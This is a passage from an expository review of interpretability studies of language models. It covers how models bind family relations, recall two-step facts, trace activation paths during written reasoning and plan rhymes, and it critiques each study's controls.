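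Plots of activations in Llama-3.1-70B suggest where the positions might be. The activations differed according to both relationships at the second "daughter", but seemed to depend mainly on the latest one at "Carol". The model also gave answers closer to the donor prompt in one version of the original experiment.

The experiment could overstate the importance of stored links. The mosaic takes its activations from the donor only up to "Carol", so the final full stop still comes from the control prompt. If the model worked out the whole family at the full stop and recorded it there, it would also answer as the control prompt implies. Replacing the full stop as well would test this.

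The prompts are also very short. With three people, there is only one two-step relationship to find, along with its inverse, so a model gains little by working out positions in advance. It might work them out in advance for a longer chain.

### One-way false memories

To answer "Who is Beth's mother?", the model has to find Beth's role from her name, then her mother's role, then the name that goes with that role. Qin and colleagues looked for the first and last of these steps in the model's attention heads. For each head, every earlier word has a key, which determines how strongly the head attends to that word, and a value, which the head copies. A head would need names in the keys to find a role from a name, and names in the values to find a name from a role.

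The researchers tested the order of these steps by averaging keys or values over 100 prompts with different names, which removes the names and leaves the roles. The models still answered correctly when names remained only in the keys of earlier layers and the values of later ones, but not with the reverse arrangement. The researchers then removed names from more and more places in Gemma-3-27B, until only about 200 keys and values, roughly 1% of the total, still contained them. These were enough for the model to answer the questions, though sometimes the other keys and values were enough too.

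They used the set to replace the values that supply Alice's name with the corresponding values for Daisy. Gemma still answered "Beth" when asked for Alice's daughter, but it wrongly answered "Daisy" when asked for Beth's mother.

The two answers cannot both be true of the same family, but the mechanism explains them. The first question contains Alice's name, so the model finds her role through the keys, which the researchers had not changed. The second question requires the model to retrieve her name through the values, which they had changed.

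The effect depends on how the question uses the names. "Is Beth's mother Daisy?" and "Is Daisy's daughter Beth?" each contain two names, so the model can answer by finding both roles and comparing them. When the researchers replaced Alice's keys with Daisy's, the model answered yes to both questions.

The false memories are good evidence that the model looks up names and roles separately, but they don't show that it connects the roles with links instead of positions. A city map with two indexes, one from street names to squares and one from squares to street names, would produce the same kind of contradiction if somebody changed only one index.

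### How a map and a list of links can both appear

The grid studies and the family experiments seem to give opposite answers, but the tasks differ in several ways.

| | Words on a grid | People in a family |
|---|---|---|
| Items | 15 or more | 3 |
| What the text gives | Which words are neighbours | A named relationship, such as "has daughter" |
| How often | Each link many times | Each link once |
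| Usual question | One link away | One or two links away |
| What researchers examined | Averages over many occurrences | Activations for single statements |

The repetition and the averaging both make a grid easier to see. When a word has followed each of its neighbours many times, its average activation reflects all of them, and a plot of such averages looks like a map. Two statements about a family don't produce a comparable set of activations to average. A grid of words could therefore emerge from the same kind of information that Qin and colleagues found for families, namely which items are linked.

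Named relationships also support inferences that neighbours alone don't. "Daughter of a daughter" means granddaughter in any family, and the model learned this in training. In a random walk, the step from "apple" to "bird" has no label, so the model would have to infer that it goes in the same direction as the step from "sand" to "sun" before it could move two squares to the right. Lepori and colleagues' models did better when given coordinates, which supply that information.

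Qin and colleagues call the structure they found a cognitive map. It fits the broad sense of the term because it supports inferences that the prompt doesn't state. But they also describe it as a graph, with roles connected by labelled links, and compare the model's procedure to that of a classical symbol-processing machine. That description doesn't require distances between people or a direction that means "older". Following two links to answer a question could still be called following a path through a list of facts.

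Models may work differently when the text describes movement. In An and colleagues' movement task, the model seemed to use an encoded position, which is closer to path integration.

Longer chains would better test whether models ever do the same with abstract relations. Suppose a prompt describes six generations of one family. If a model combines links at question time, Alice's relationship to the last person should be harder to work out than her relationship to Beth, because there are more links to follow. A model that keeps positions could compare Alice's position with the last person's directly. Changing the first link would also shift the position of everyone after it in such a model, whereas a model that stores links would keep the later ones unchanged.

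## Two-step recall of facts in one forward pass

A language model can combine facts it learned in training, as well as facts given in the prompt. The prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" doesn't mention Texas, and a model that continues with "Austin" does so without writing an intermediate step. The model might identify Texas first and then its capital, or it might have learned a direct association between Dallas and Austin from its training text.

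### From Dallas to Austin

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) trained an auxiliary network of 30 million sparse features to imitate the neurons of Claude 3.5 Haiku. They measured how strongly the features active on this prompt influenced one another, and manually grouped features with similar roles.

Features for Dallas, with some help from features for "state", activate features for Texas. In parallel, features for the word "capital" activate a "say a capital" group, which raises the probability of capital names in general. The Texas and "say a capital" groups then both raise the probability of "Austin", partly through "say Austin" features specific to that word. The Dallas features also connect directly to the "say Austin" features, so Haiku seems to use the two-step path and the direct association at the same time.

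Two general influences can together pick out one city. In a made-up example, each group multiplies the odds of the words it favours by 20.

| Word | Factor from Texas | Factor from "say a capital" | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Austin | 20 | 20 | 400 |
| Houston | 20 | 1 | 20 |
| Sacramento | 1 | 20 | 20 |

The model ranks Austin above other capitals only because of the Texas group, and above other words associated with Texas only because of the "say a capital" group.

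The auxiliary network only approximates Haiku, so the researchers tested these paths by changing features in Haiku itself. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features switched off too, and the top answers became Albany and Sacramento, each with about a third of the probability. When they suppressed the "say a capital" features, the top answer became "Texas". Both results fit the pattern in the example.

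They then replaced Texas. They ran Haiku on similar prompts about other cities, noted which features represented the state or country, and activated those features in the Dallas prompt while suppressing the ones for Texas. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* gives these results:

| City in the other prompt | Replacement for Texas | Strength | Top answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oakland | California | 2× | Sacramento, 97% |
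| Savannah | Georgia | 2× | Atlanta, 78% |
| Vancouver | British Columbia | 8× | Victoria, 92% |
| Shanghai | China | 8× | Beijing, 66% |
| Thessaloniki | Byzantine Empire | 8× | Constantinople, 93% |

The prompt still contained "Dallas" in every case, so the answer depends on a step that isn't in the text. The second step also works with a country or an ancient empire, although the prompt asks about a state. But these replacements needed four times the strength, and the researchers suggest they fit less naturally into the mechanism.

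The experiment doesn't show how much the shortcut normally contributes. Lindsey and colleagues suppressed features by setting them to minus twice their usual value, which pushes the model away from Texas rather than just removing Texas. A push that strong could hide the effect of a shortcut that matters in ordinary runs. They also report that their method gives a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that they chose their examples from the successes.

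### "Capital of" as a fixed shift

If the second step were a movement, "capital of" would shift the model's state in the same way for every country. In symbols, with s for the vector of the subject (Poland) and o for that of the answer (Warsaw),

o = s + r

where r is the same for all countries.

Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic*, found something close to this in GPT-2 Medium, a small early OpenAI model. They read the model's provisional prediction at each layer by comparing the activation with the unembeddings. For a question about Poland's capital, the prediction changed from "Poland" at layer 18 to "Warsaw" at layer 19, when a block of neurons added its output to the activation.

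The researchers then reused that added vector in a prompt with no hint about capitals, a repeating string of unrelated words such as "table mug free China". The model would normally continue the pattern with "China". When they replaced the output of the neurons in layers 18 to 23 with vectors saved from the Poland question, "Beijing" became the top prediction.

Across countries and territories, the vector raised the correct capital from about tenth place to third on average, and to first place in 21% of cases. It had no real effect in about 37%. A similar vector for capitalizing a word succeeded 54% of the time, and one for the past tense only 8%.

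A fixed shift can't contain the fact that Beijing is the capital of China, because it is the same for every country. If the model applied the shift just before its output, the formula for next-token probabilities would split into two factors:

P(y) ∝ exp(s · γ(y)) × exp(r · γ(y))

The second factor can make capitals more likely than other words, but only the first can make Beijing more likely than Paris. So either the country's vector must already point towards its capital, or later layers must add that fact. Similarly, in Haiku, the Texas feature corresponds to the first factor and the "say a capital" feature to the second.

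Merullo and colleagues found the mechanism only for one-to-one relations, such as countries and capitals. The algebra suggests why. France and Germany are both in Europe, so a shift r for "is on the continent of" would require

France + r = Europe and Germany + r = Europe

which makes France and Germany the same vector. A real model only needs Europe to be the best match, so it has some leeway, but the shift preserves every difference between the two countries when the answer requires it to ignore them.

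*Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces* (2025) points to a related problem. A model's vector for "boat" also encodes that the word starts with "b", rhymes with "coat" and is a singular noun. A shift from "boat" to "water" would include this information as well as the meaning. The paper argues that this kind of arithmetic works only within the part of the activation that encodes meaning.

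### Relations as linear maps

A linear map can discard information that a shift has to keep. It multiplies the subject's vector by a matrix W before adding a constant b:

o = Ws + b

Suppose France is (1, 0.2), Germany is (1, 0.9) and Japan is (−1, 0.5), and W keeps the first number and sets the second to zero. With b = 0, the map sends France and Germany to (1, 0) and Japan to (−1, 0), so it gives the right continent for all three. A translation is the special case in which W leaves every vector unchanged.

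Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, tested such maps on 47 relations, mainly in GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters. They calculated W from the model itself instead of training it as a probe. For each of eight examples of a relation, they worked out how a tiny change in the subject's activation would change the model's final activation, and averaged the results. They then applied the map to new subjects and counted how often it gave the same first token as the full model.

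For 48% of the relations, the map matched the model's answers for most subjects. It did better than a fixed shift for every type of relation, including factual, common-sense (such as the colour of a banana) and linguistic ones. It failed most clearly on companies' chief executives. GPT-J named 69 of them correctly, but no linear method reproduced more than 6% of its answers. The map generally did worst on relations whose answers are names of people or companies, perhaps because one layer cannot linearly encode so many possible answers.

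The researchers also ran the map backwards to test cause and effect. To change Miles Davis's instrument from trumpet to guitar, they added

W⁻¹(guitar − trumpet)

to the activation at his name, using an approximate inverse. For the relations they examined in detail, this worked about as well as replacing his activation with that of a guitarist. Relations that the map predicted well were also the ones it could edit well.

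*Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) extends the part of this result that concerns what can be read from activations. It tested whether a linear probe could map a subject's activation directly to the answer's unembedding. On subjects held out of training, the mean reciprocal rank of the correct answer was 0.69 for facts about people and 0.44 for facts about films, where 1 would mean the correct answer always ranked first. These results show that the activation contains information about the answer, but they don't show how the model retrieves it.

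Calling a linear map a movement stretches the word. The distance and direction travelled are

o − s = (W − I)s + b

where I is the matrix that changes nothing. Unless W equals I, the step depends on the starting point, unlike a pace north. The rule is the same for every subject, but so is the rule "find this country in the table and read the next column".

Linear maps also don't require an intermediate stop. Applying one map for "state containing" and another for "capital of" gives

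W₂(W₁s + b₁) + b₂ = (W₂W₁)s + (W₂b₁ + b₂)

which is a single linear map from Dallas to Austin. A model could learn the combined relation and never represent Texas. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) describes it as unclear which of the two models do in general, so the evidence has to come from the intermediate item itself.

### When the first step comes too late

Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, looked for the intermediate item, or bridge, in six open models. In one of their questions, "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", the bridge is John Lennon and the answer is Yoko Ono. They removed questions that a model could answer without the song or without the word "performer", since the model might answer those by a shortcut instead of recalling both facts.

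They read each activation by patching it into a separate prompt that leads the model to describe what the activation represents. For activations at the end of phrases like "the performer of Imagine", this produced the bridge in 41% to 78% of cases, depending on the model and on whether it had answered correctly. The table gives the average layer at which the bridge first became readable at the end of the phrase, and the average layer at which the answer first became readable at the last token of the original prompt.

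| Model | Layers | Bridge, correct answers | Bridge, wrong answers | Final answer, correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 7B | 32 | 8.9 | 9.1 | 16.2 |
| LLaMA 2 13B | 40 | 7.7 | 7.4 | 16.9 |
| LLaMA 3 8B | 32 | 8.9 | 11.9 | 13.5 |
| LLaMA 3 70B | 80 | 27.1 | 29.2 | 30.7 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 32 | 5.4 | 4.9 | 14.1 |
| Pythia 12B | 36 | 5.0 | 6.3 | 13.5 |

The bridge came before the answer in every model, as expected if recall happens in two steps. The wrong answers were to questions where the model could recall both facts separately but failed to combine them. Biran and colleagues suggest that the model sometimes identifies the bridge too late. Each layer has its own weights and runs once per forward pass. If the neurons that connect Lennon to Ono are in layer 10, a model that identifies Lennon at layer 12 can no longer use them in that pass.

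The researchers tested this by "back-patching". They took an activation from a later layer, put it into an earlier layer at the same token, and let the model continue, so it could use the layers in between a second time. This could correct up to 66% of the wrong answers.

That figure counts a case as a success if any pair of layers works, and a model with 32 layers has nearly 500 possible pairs. It shows that many failures are recoverable, but it doesn't show that the model usually fails for this reason. The averages in the table only partly support the explanation, because the bridge appeared slightly earlier in the wrong answers for two of the six models and barely later for a third.

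When recall fails because the first step finishes too late, the failure is evidence against describing recall as movement through a uniform space. In such a space, a second step would be possible from wherever the first one ended. In a language model, the result of the first step must also be available before the layers that can perform the second.

### Unspoken steps in newer models

Later studies have also found intermediate items in newer models. *Latent Concept Disentanglement in Transformer-based Language Models* (2025) gave Gemma-2-27B lists that paired a city with the capital of its country, such as "Lausanne, Bern", without naming the country. The paper reports evidence that the model infers the country first, mostly using a small set of attention heads.

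In July 2026, researchers at Anthropic published more systematic tests in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Their method, the Jacobian lens, extends Hernandez and colleagues' approximation from single relations to the model's output in general. For each word in the vocabulary, it finds a direction in the activations that makes the model more likely to write that word, immediately or later, on average over a thousand texts.

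For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the amounts of "spider" and "ant" in the activations and left everything else unchanged, the answer changed from 8 to 6.

On 50 such prompts, replacing the intermediate item with a random one of the same kind produced the answer matching the new item in 54% of trials with Claude Haiku 4.5 and in 70% with both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. These results support a general claim much better than the Dallas prompt does, though the swap still failed in many trials.

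The "spider" direction might contain a little of the answer "8", in which case exchanging it would change the answer directly. To test this, the researchers exchanged intermediate items and answers at different depths in Sonnet and compared the effects. Exchanging the intermediate items took effect about 17 percent earlier, which suggests that the model uses "spider" before it has worked out the number of legs.

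Another test examined which parts of a model's representation of the intermediate item affect its answer. The researchers built a probe for each item by averaging activations over prompts that implied it in different ways. They split each probe into a part made of Jacobian-lens directions, which explained 10% to 15% of its variation, and a remainder. Swapping the Jacobian-lens part changed the answer as intended in 61% of 90 prompts, while swapping the remainder did so in 28%. When the researchers stopped the remainder from altering the lens directions downstream, its success rate fell to 6%. Most of the information that identifies China in an activation therefore seems to play little direct part in recalling its capital.

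The same method can track more than one unspoken step. When Opus 4.5 calculated (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens ranked 21 highest, then 42, then 49 at progressively later layers. Patching confirmed that each value mattered at about the depth where it appeared.

### A chain of lookups

The Anthropic researchers also tested whether different relations use the same intermediate representation. In questions about France's capital, main language and continent, they used the same intervention to replace the representation of France with that of China, and the model gave the corresponding facts about China. The swap worked in 76 of 192 trials with countries, months, animals and number words, and in 101 at double strength. It worked best for countries and worst for number words. When it works, several mechanisms seem to use the same representation of China.

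Suppressing the ten strongest lens directions at each token, across a wide band of layers, reduced accuracy on two-step questions almost to zero. It also badly hurt performance on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions that require the model to produce an answer, but barely affected multiple-choice knowledge tests. Anthropic's summary of the work concludes that recalling simple facts doesn't require these representations, but the TriviaQA result complicates that conclusion. The drop in accuracy may depend partly on whether the model has to produce an answer or choose one, as well as on whether the question takes one step or two.

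A further experiment suggests that countries act as separate entries rather than points on a continuous path. The researchers blended the input vectors of two countries and placed the blend after phrases such as "My sister has always wanted to visit". In early layers, the activation varied smoothly with the proportions of the blend. From a little over a third of the way through the model, it settled near one country or the other, switching sharply between them as the proportions changed. Weekdays behaved differently, since steering to positions between two of them along their curve gave sensible mixtures of answers.

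The evidence favours a mixture of mechanisms, mostly lookup. Models often pass through an unspoken intermediate item, and changing that item changes the answer, so the process has real steps in a definite order. But a fixed shift works for only some relations, and even for those it can't supply the particular fact. The shortcut from Dallas to Austin is a single lookup, and the path through Texas looks like two lookups in a row.

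A stronger test of movement would be to estimate the map for "capital of" from one-step questions about some states, then apply it to the activation that represents Texas partway through the Dallas question. If the map predicted the change that follows, including for states left out of the fitting, the second step would at least be the same operation applied from different starting points. If each state needed its own correction, the second step would be closer to looking up answers in a table.

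## Written reasoning as a path through activation space

When a model answers the Dallas question in one pass, "Texas" never appears in the text. In a chain of thought, the model writes down its intermediate steps, producing a series of activations. Several research groups treat this series as a path through activation space, with a speed and turns, and ask whether its shape reveals how the model reasons.

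Any list of vectors forms a path when joined in order, so even text that contains no reasoning, such as a shopping list, produces one. The path supports a claim about reasoning only if its shape depends on the reasoning in particular and changing the path changes the conclusion.

### Position, velocity and curvature

Take a solution with three steps, and suppose that activations have only two dimensions. The model gives the steps these positions:

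y₁ = (0, 0), y₂ = (3, 0), y₃ = (3, 4)

Velocity is the change from one step to the next, so it is (3, 0) and then (0, 4). Each step counts as one unit of time, however many words it contains.

Curvature measures how sharply the path bends at the middle step. Exactly one circle passes through any three points that don't lie on a line, and the Menger curvature is 1 divided by that circle's radius. It equals

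2 sin θ / ‖y₃ − y₁‖

where θ is the angle between the two velocities. Here θ is 90° and the distance from the first point to the third is 5, so the curvature is 0.4. A straight path has a curvature of 0.

Now suppose translating the solution into German adds (10, 10) to every position. The positions become (10, 10), (13, 10) and (13, 14), but the velocities and the curvature stay the same. Subtracting each position from the next cancels anything constant throughout a text, which may include much of its language and topic.

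### One argument in many topics and languages

Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Reasoning*, used this property to look for logical form. They had GPT-5 write 30 abstract arguments of 8 to 16 steps, then rewrite each one for 20 topics in English, Chinese, German and Japanese. One argument begins with "A → B". In the weather version, A is moisture converging over the city and B is thunderclouds developing. In the finance version, A is a firm's earnings covering its interest payments by a wide enough margin and B is the firm being able to meet its obligations.

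The researchers fed these texts to six models from the Qwen and Llama families, with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. For each step, they averaged the last-layer activations over the step's tokens. They then compared pairs of texts, using cosine similarity for positions and velocities and correlation for curvatures. The table shows the averages for Qwen3 0.6B, with the results for randomly ordered sentences in brackets.

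| Quantity | Same logic | Same topic | Same language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position | 0.26 (0.30) | 0.30 (0.33) | 0.85 (0.81) |
| Velocity | 0.17 (0.02) | 0.07 (0.02) | 0.08 (0.04) |
| Curvature | 0.53 (0.02) | 0.11 (0.03) | 0.13 (0.04) |

Position mostly reflects the language of the text, and topic affects it barely more than logic does. Velocity and curvature are more alike in texts that share an argument. The other models gave similar results. Zhou and colleagues conclude that logic governs the velocity of reasoning, and they see this as evidence against the idea that language models only imitate the surface of text.

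The match in velocity is weak. A cosine of 0.17 corresponds to an angle of about 80°, so the paths of two texts with the same argument still move in mostly different directions. The match in curvature is stronger, but curvature doesn't depend on direction, so this match shows only that the two paths tend to bend sharply at the same steps.

### Wording, order and overlap

Texts with the same logic also share much of their wording. The weather and finance texts both start with two "if … then" sentences, followed by a "for any" sentence and two plain statements of fact. Both then draw conclusions that cite earlier steps by number. The change from an "if" sentence to a "for any" sentence could move the activations in a similar way in both texts, even if the activations did not depend on whether the argument was valid. Translating the texts into German would not remove this effect, because German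 has equivalent constructions.

Shuffling the sentences doesn't separate the two explanations. If each text gets its own random order, the fourth sentence of one no longer has the same form as the fourth sentence of another. Any property compared step by step, even word count, would then stop matching across texts.

A better control would keep most of the wording but make the inference invalid. In the weather text, "From [1] and [5], thunderclouds develop" could become "From [1] and [5], temperatures drop at the airport". If the path hardly changed, it would be tracking the form of the sentences. Zhou and colleagues did not run this test, compare the arguments with matched non-reasoning text, or intervene on the activations. Their theory covers only how a model processes text it receives, so they don't relate the paths to answers a model generates.

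Smoothness is weak evidence too, because it can come from overlapping context. Imagine a list of unrelated sentences, each with a random vector x, and plot the running average m. When the tenth sentence arrives, the average moves only a tenth of the way towards it:

m₁₀ = m₉ + (x₁₀ − m₉) / 10

The path therefore settles into small steps even though the sentences are unrelated. Zhou and colleagues report that activations for isolated sentences look random and that a smooth flow appears once each step includes the preceding context, which is roughly what overlapping context would produce. Their step vectors average only the current step's tokens, but the activations for those tokens already include information from earlier ones through attention. In their mathematical argument for a smooth curve, they fade each token in gradually. They present the smoothness as an assumption that makes the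 geometry well defined, not as a description of the model's computation.

### Law, science, code and mathematics

Zhou and colleagues wrote the reasoning in advance. Anderson (2026), in *The Geometry of Thought*, instead had Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters write their own reasoning, producing over 25,000 chains of thought in four domains. Each path starts at the last token of the prompt and has one point for every token the model writes.

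Anderson's measure of dimension is the number of axes needed to capture 95% of the variation among a set of points. Alignment measures how closely the lines from each path's start to its end match their average direction, and is 1 if they all point the same way.

| Domain | Questions | Dimension, 8B and 70B | Alignment, 8B and 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 5,000 | 501, 274 | 0.72, 0.94 |
| Science | 500 | 237, 235 | higher by 0.15 at 70B |
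| Code | 164 | 115, 92 | 0.46, 0.63 |
| Mathematics | 7,473 | 501, 501 | about 0.95 at both sizes |

Anderson concludes that legal reasoning "crystallizes" in the larger model into a few standard routes, while reasoning in science and mathematics stays "liquid".

But these dimensions describe only the starting points of the paths. They measure how varied the prompts are in the model's representation before it writes anything. They also depend on the number of questions, since 164 points can vary along at most 163 axes. And the value 501 appears in three of the eight conditions, which suggests that the calculation stopped at a ceiling of 500 axes. If it did, the dimension for mathematics may have changed with model size without the change appearing in the results.

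The finding that the paths for law become ten times less "tangled" has a similar problem. It is based on the ratio of the dimension of the starting points to that of a typical single path. Dividing the reported dimensions by the reported ratios gives a single-path dimension of 51 in four of the conditions, again just above a round number, and about 280 for law in the larger model. Most of the tenfold change therefore comes from the single paths having more dimensions, not from the starting points having fewer.

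Alignment uses the ends of the paths, and every path runs from the end of a prompt to the end of an answer. The prompts within a domain also all request the same format. A general shift from "about to answer" to "finished" would therefore produce high alignment regardless of the reasoning in between.

Anderson also finds that the cosine between successive velocities is about −0.4 in every condition. The paper calls this a universal oscillation and suggests that attention heads and neurons pull the activations in opposite directions. Unrelated points give almost the same result. Let a, b and c be vectors of length 1 at right angles to one another. Then

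(b − a) · (c − b) = −b · b = −1

Each of the two velocities has length √2, so the cosine is −0.5. A path through random points zigzags because each step tends to undo part of the previous one. A value of −0.4 suggests that the last-layer activations of neighbouring tokens are only slightly more alike than those of unrelated tokens.

Finally, Anderson tested whether a small network could predict the final activation of a path from the starting activation and the first move. A separately trained decoder then turned this prediction into an answer. On held-out legal classification questions, the answer was right 63.6% of the time, about ten percentage points above the baselines. This test used only the 8-billion-parameter model.

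The result doesn't show that the network found a shortcut through the reasoning, because the prompt alone may make one area of law much more likely than the others, and a model's answer may be fixed before it writes anything. Comparing the result with that of a decoder trained directly on the starting activation would show how much the predicted endpoint adds. Anderson acknowledges that the domains' datasets differ in ways that could affect the geometry, and that the study includes no causal tests.

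### Why longer paths look less direct

*Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently* (Gjølbye, Hansen and Koyejo, 2026) shows how much the length of a text can distort such measures. It defines directness as the straight-line distance from start to finish divided by the length of the path. In the three-step example, directness is 5/7, or 0.71. For a path through unrelated points, all equally far apart, it is 1 divided by the number of moves, or 0.1 after ten moves and 0.01 after a hundred. Models write more about hard problems, so their paths look less direct even if nothing else about the paths has changed.

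The researchers gave 1,500 problems in programming, mathematics and logic to six models trained to reason at length and to similar models without that training. They estimated each problem's difficulty from how often 32 models solved it. For the reasoning models on programming problems, the median correlation between difficulty and directness was −0.73. After the researchers removed the part of directness that length predicted, the correlation was +0.41, compared with −0.04 for the ordinary models. The two groups differed much less in mathematics (+0.05 and −0.11) and hardly at all in logic (+0.26 and +0.24).

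Training a model to reason seems to change the shape of its paths through activation space on hard programming problems, and the pattern already appears in the first tenth of the solution. Its cause is unknown. Gjølbye and colleagues pushed activations along the direction a probe uses to estimate difficulty, but stronger pushes didn't produce correspondingly larger changes in the path.

### Pushing a solution back towards the usual path

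*LLM Reasoning as Trajectories* (Sun, Dong and colleagues, 2026) reports interventions that had more effect. The researchers had three versions of Llama 3.1 8B solve school mathematics problems in numbered steps, and recorded the activation just before each "Step" marker. Linear classifiers could predict from this activation which step was coming next, with over 99% accuracy for the first step at every layer. The same classifiers were still 83% to 93% accurate on solutions written without a prescribed format. Classifiers trained on shuffled labels reached only 59%.

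The model evidently tracks how far it has got in a solution, but this may not be specific to reasoning. It needs the number to write "Step 4", and in unnumbered text it could count paragraphs much as Haiku counts characters. Applying the classifiers to a recipe with numbered steps would test whether the tracking depends on reasoning. *Rethinking Reasoning Paths as Phase-Structured Trajectories* (2026) also points out that the second step may set up the problem in one solution and contain the main computation in another, so it groups steps by phase instead of by number.

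Sun and colleagues also predicted whether a solution would be correct. Their score is the chance that the predictor ranks a random correct solution above a random incorrect one, so guessing gives 0.5. The best predictor scored 0.85, compared with 0.65 for one that used only the number of steps. Balancing the lengths of the solutions barely lowered the best score. They infer that correctness depends on how the model reaches its final state as well as on the state itself. Averaged over layers, however, the activation just before the answer scored 0.81 on its own, and adding the last move raised this only to 0.83. The predictor also transferred poorly, scoring 0.64 on general-knowledge questions and 0.60 on freely written solutions to the original kind of problem.

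Other researchers describe the path differently. *How Hard Does It Think?* (2026) finds that activations change less at critical steps before a solution goes wrong. *Truth as a Trajectory* (2026) uses the changes between layers to predict whether reasoning is valid, and argues that speed and curvature omit the direction of those changes.

For their main intervention, Sun and colleagues averaged the activations of correct solutions at each step to obtain an "ideal" path. When a new solution moved too far from this path, they pushed the activation back towards the average for that step. Accuracy rose from 75.4% to 83.0% on problems with six steps and from 67.7% to 75.4% on problems with seven. Accuracy hardly changed on shorter problems. The percentages are consistent with groups of 171 and 65 problems, which would mean gains of 13 and 5 correct answers.

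This is better evidence that the path matters than any measure of its shape. But an average over many problems can't contain any one problem's numbers, so the push may restore something general, such as a state in which the model continues reasoning instead of stopping. The main results don't include an equally large push in a random direction or a push towards the average for the wrong step. Either would help to narrow down the cause.

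A separate experiment shows that such a general state exists. The researchers computed the average difference between activations in the middle of a solution and at its end. Shifting activations along this direction shortened solutions, and shifting them the opposite way lengthened them. Small shifts had little effect on accuracy, but large ones made the model repeat itself in a loop.

The next table shows which controls the four main studies ran.

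| Study | Shuffling | Matched non-reasoning text | Correction for length | Intervention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | Sentences, in one model | No | No | No |
| Anderson | No | No | No | No |
| Gjølbye and colleagues | No | No | Yes | Yes, without a clear effect |
| Sun and colleagues | Step labels | No | Yes, when predicting correctness | Yes |

The most serious gap is the lack of a comparison with non-reasoning text. Without one, it is unclear whether these paths are specific to reasoning or occur in any long, organized text.

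None of these studies tested whether a specific inference is a movement through activation space, either. A suitable experiment would change one intermediate result in the activations, for example from 12 apples to 15, while the text still said 12, and check which number the later steps use. If they used 12, the model would be getting the result from the text, and the path through activation space would be a by-product of writing it.

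### Feeding activations back in place of words

In an ordinary chain of thought, every token has a fixed input vector, so the inputs jump between a limited number of points. Zhou and colleagues cite 2024 work by Hao and colleagues, who removed this restriction by training language models to reason in a continuous space, where an input vector need not correspond to any token.

*Geometric Latent Reasoning Induces Shorter Generations in LLMs* (2026) treats the written chain of thought as a path through the input vectors and lets the model deviate slightly from it. The method assumes that points close to a token's vector remain meaningful inputs, but not that arbitrary points do. This limited assumption is consistent with the damage that straight-line steering caused in the weekday case.

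A model of this kind comes closer to moving through a continuous space, because its intermediate states can fall between words. But researchers designed it to work this way, so its success would not show that a model writing ordinary text reasons by continuous movement.

### Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

In all these studies, the path is a record of steps already taken. The other motor-like property is preparation, which concerns what the model represents before it writes. Rhyming verse is a convenient test of preparation because the end of a line constrains the words before it.

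In Anthropic's example from 2025, the first line of a couplet ends with "grab it", and Claude 3.5 Haiku continues with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Lindsey and colleagues found that features for "rabbit" were already active at the newline between the two lines, so the model represented a possible rhyme before writing the second line, rather than looking for one only at the last word. When they suppressed these features, Haiku wrote a line ending in "habit", which also rhymes. When they added features for "green", it wrote a line that ended in "green" and made sense but didn't rhyme.

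*Planning or Improvisation?* (2026) points out that replacing the planned word changed the line only when Lindsey and colleagues did it at the newline, several tokens before the rhyme. If the features simply made their word more likely to come next, the replacement should have worked best just before the last word.

The evidence from open models is mixed. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) trained probes to read the rhyme from activations and found that they worked much better at the newline than at the following words, particularly in larger models. This is weak evidence of a plan, because the first line has already fixed the rhyme. A model that only stored the sound of "grab it" would give the same result.

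Steering is more informative. *What's the plan?* (2026) describes a simple test that steers the model from one rhyme to another, such as from "sick" to "pain", at the newline or at the last word of the first line. If the model plans ahead, the rhyme should change several words later. This tests whether the model plans a rhyme sound, which is less specific than planning a particular word such as "rabbit".

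In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) changed rhyme features at the end of the first line in Qwen3 models. In the models with 8 to 14 billion parameters, the second line then tended to end in the new rhyme. Ameisen also worked on the Haiku study.

They also tested whether the new rhyme shaped the words leading up to it. They kept the middle of a line that the model had written under steering, removed the steering, and let the model finish the line. If the model had written the middle to suit the new rhyme, it should have continued towards that rhyme, but it returned to the original rhyme in nearly 60% of cases. It returned almost every time when given the original middle, so the middle had some influence. But with the steering on, the model was just as likely to reach the new rhyme from the original middle as from the altered one. Hanna and Ameisen conclude that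 there is little sign of strong planning backwards from the rhyme.

*Planning or Improvisation?* reports that injecting a word's features into open models while they composed a line never changed the rhyme. The injected word appeared in 1,545 lines and was the first word in 1,540 of them, so the features evidently made the model write the word at once. The paper cautions that the features were selected because they make the model write a rhyme word, and that the test can only detect a plan visible through such features. The search might have missed a feature that stored a word for later without making the model write it.

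### Preparing a line and preparing a reach

Preparation differs from action in holding something ready without producing it. In experiments on delayed reaching, a monkey sees a target but has to wait for a signal before moving. During the wait, activity in its motor cortex already depends on the target, although the arm is still. Haiku's "rabbit" features at the newline resemble this because they are active while the model writes "His" and determine a word that comes later. The features in *Planning or Improvisation?* behave more like a command to move.

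The resemblance is weaker for the movement itself. Reaches to the left and right differ from the start because the whole movement depends on where the hand is going. The equivalent in a poem would be choosing the first word of a line to suit the last. Haiku's line about "green" made sense as a whole, which suggests that Haiku did something like this. In the Qwen models, however, the chosen rhyme had little effect on the words before it, so they seem to choose the last word early without planning much of the rest of the line.

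A person can also correct a reach mid-movement if somebody moves the cup. In Haiku, replacing the planned word had no effect once the line had begun, possibly because later tokens still attend to the original plan at the newline, which a change at a later position doesn't alter. Changing the plan at the newline when the line is half written would test this, and would show whether the model adjusts the remaining words to fit the new ending.

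## How the cases compare with theories of human representation

Comparing how a language model plans a rhyme with how a person plans a reach is useful only if the account of how people plan reaches is right. The same is true of every comparison between models and human thought, and some of the best-known evidence for the human theories has not held up well.

### Conceptual metaphor

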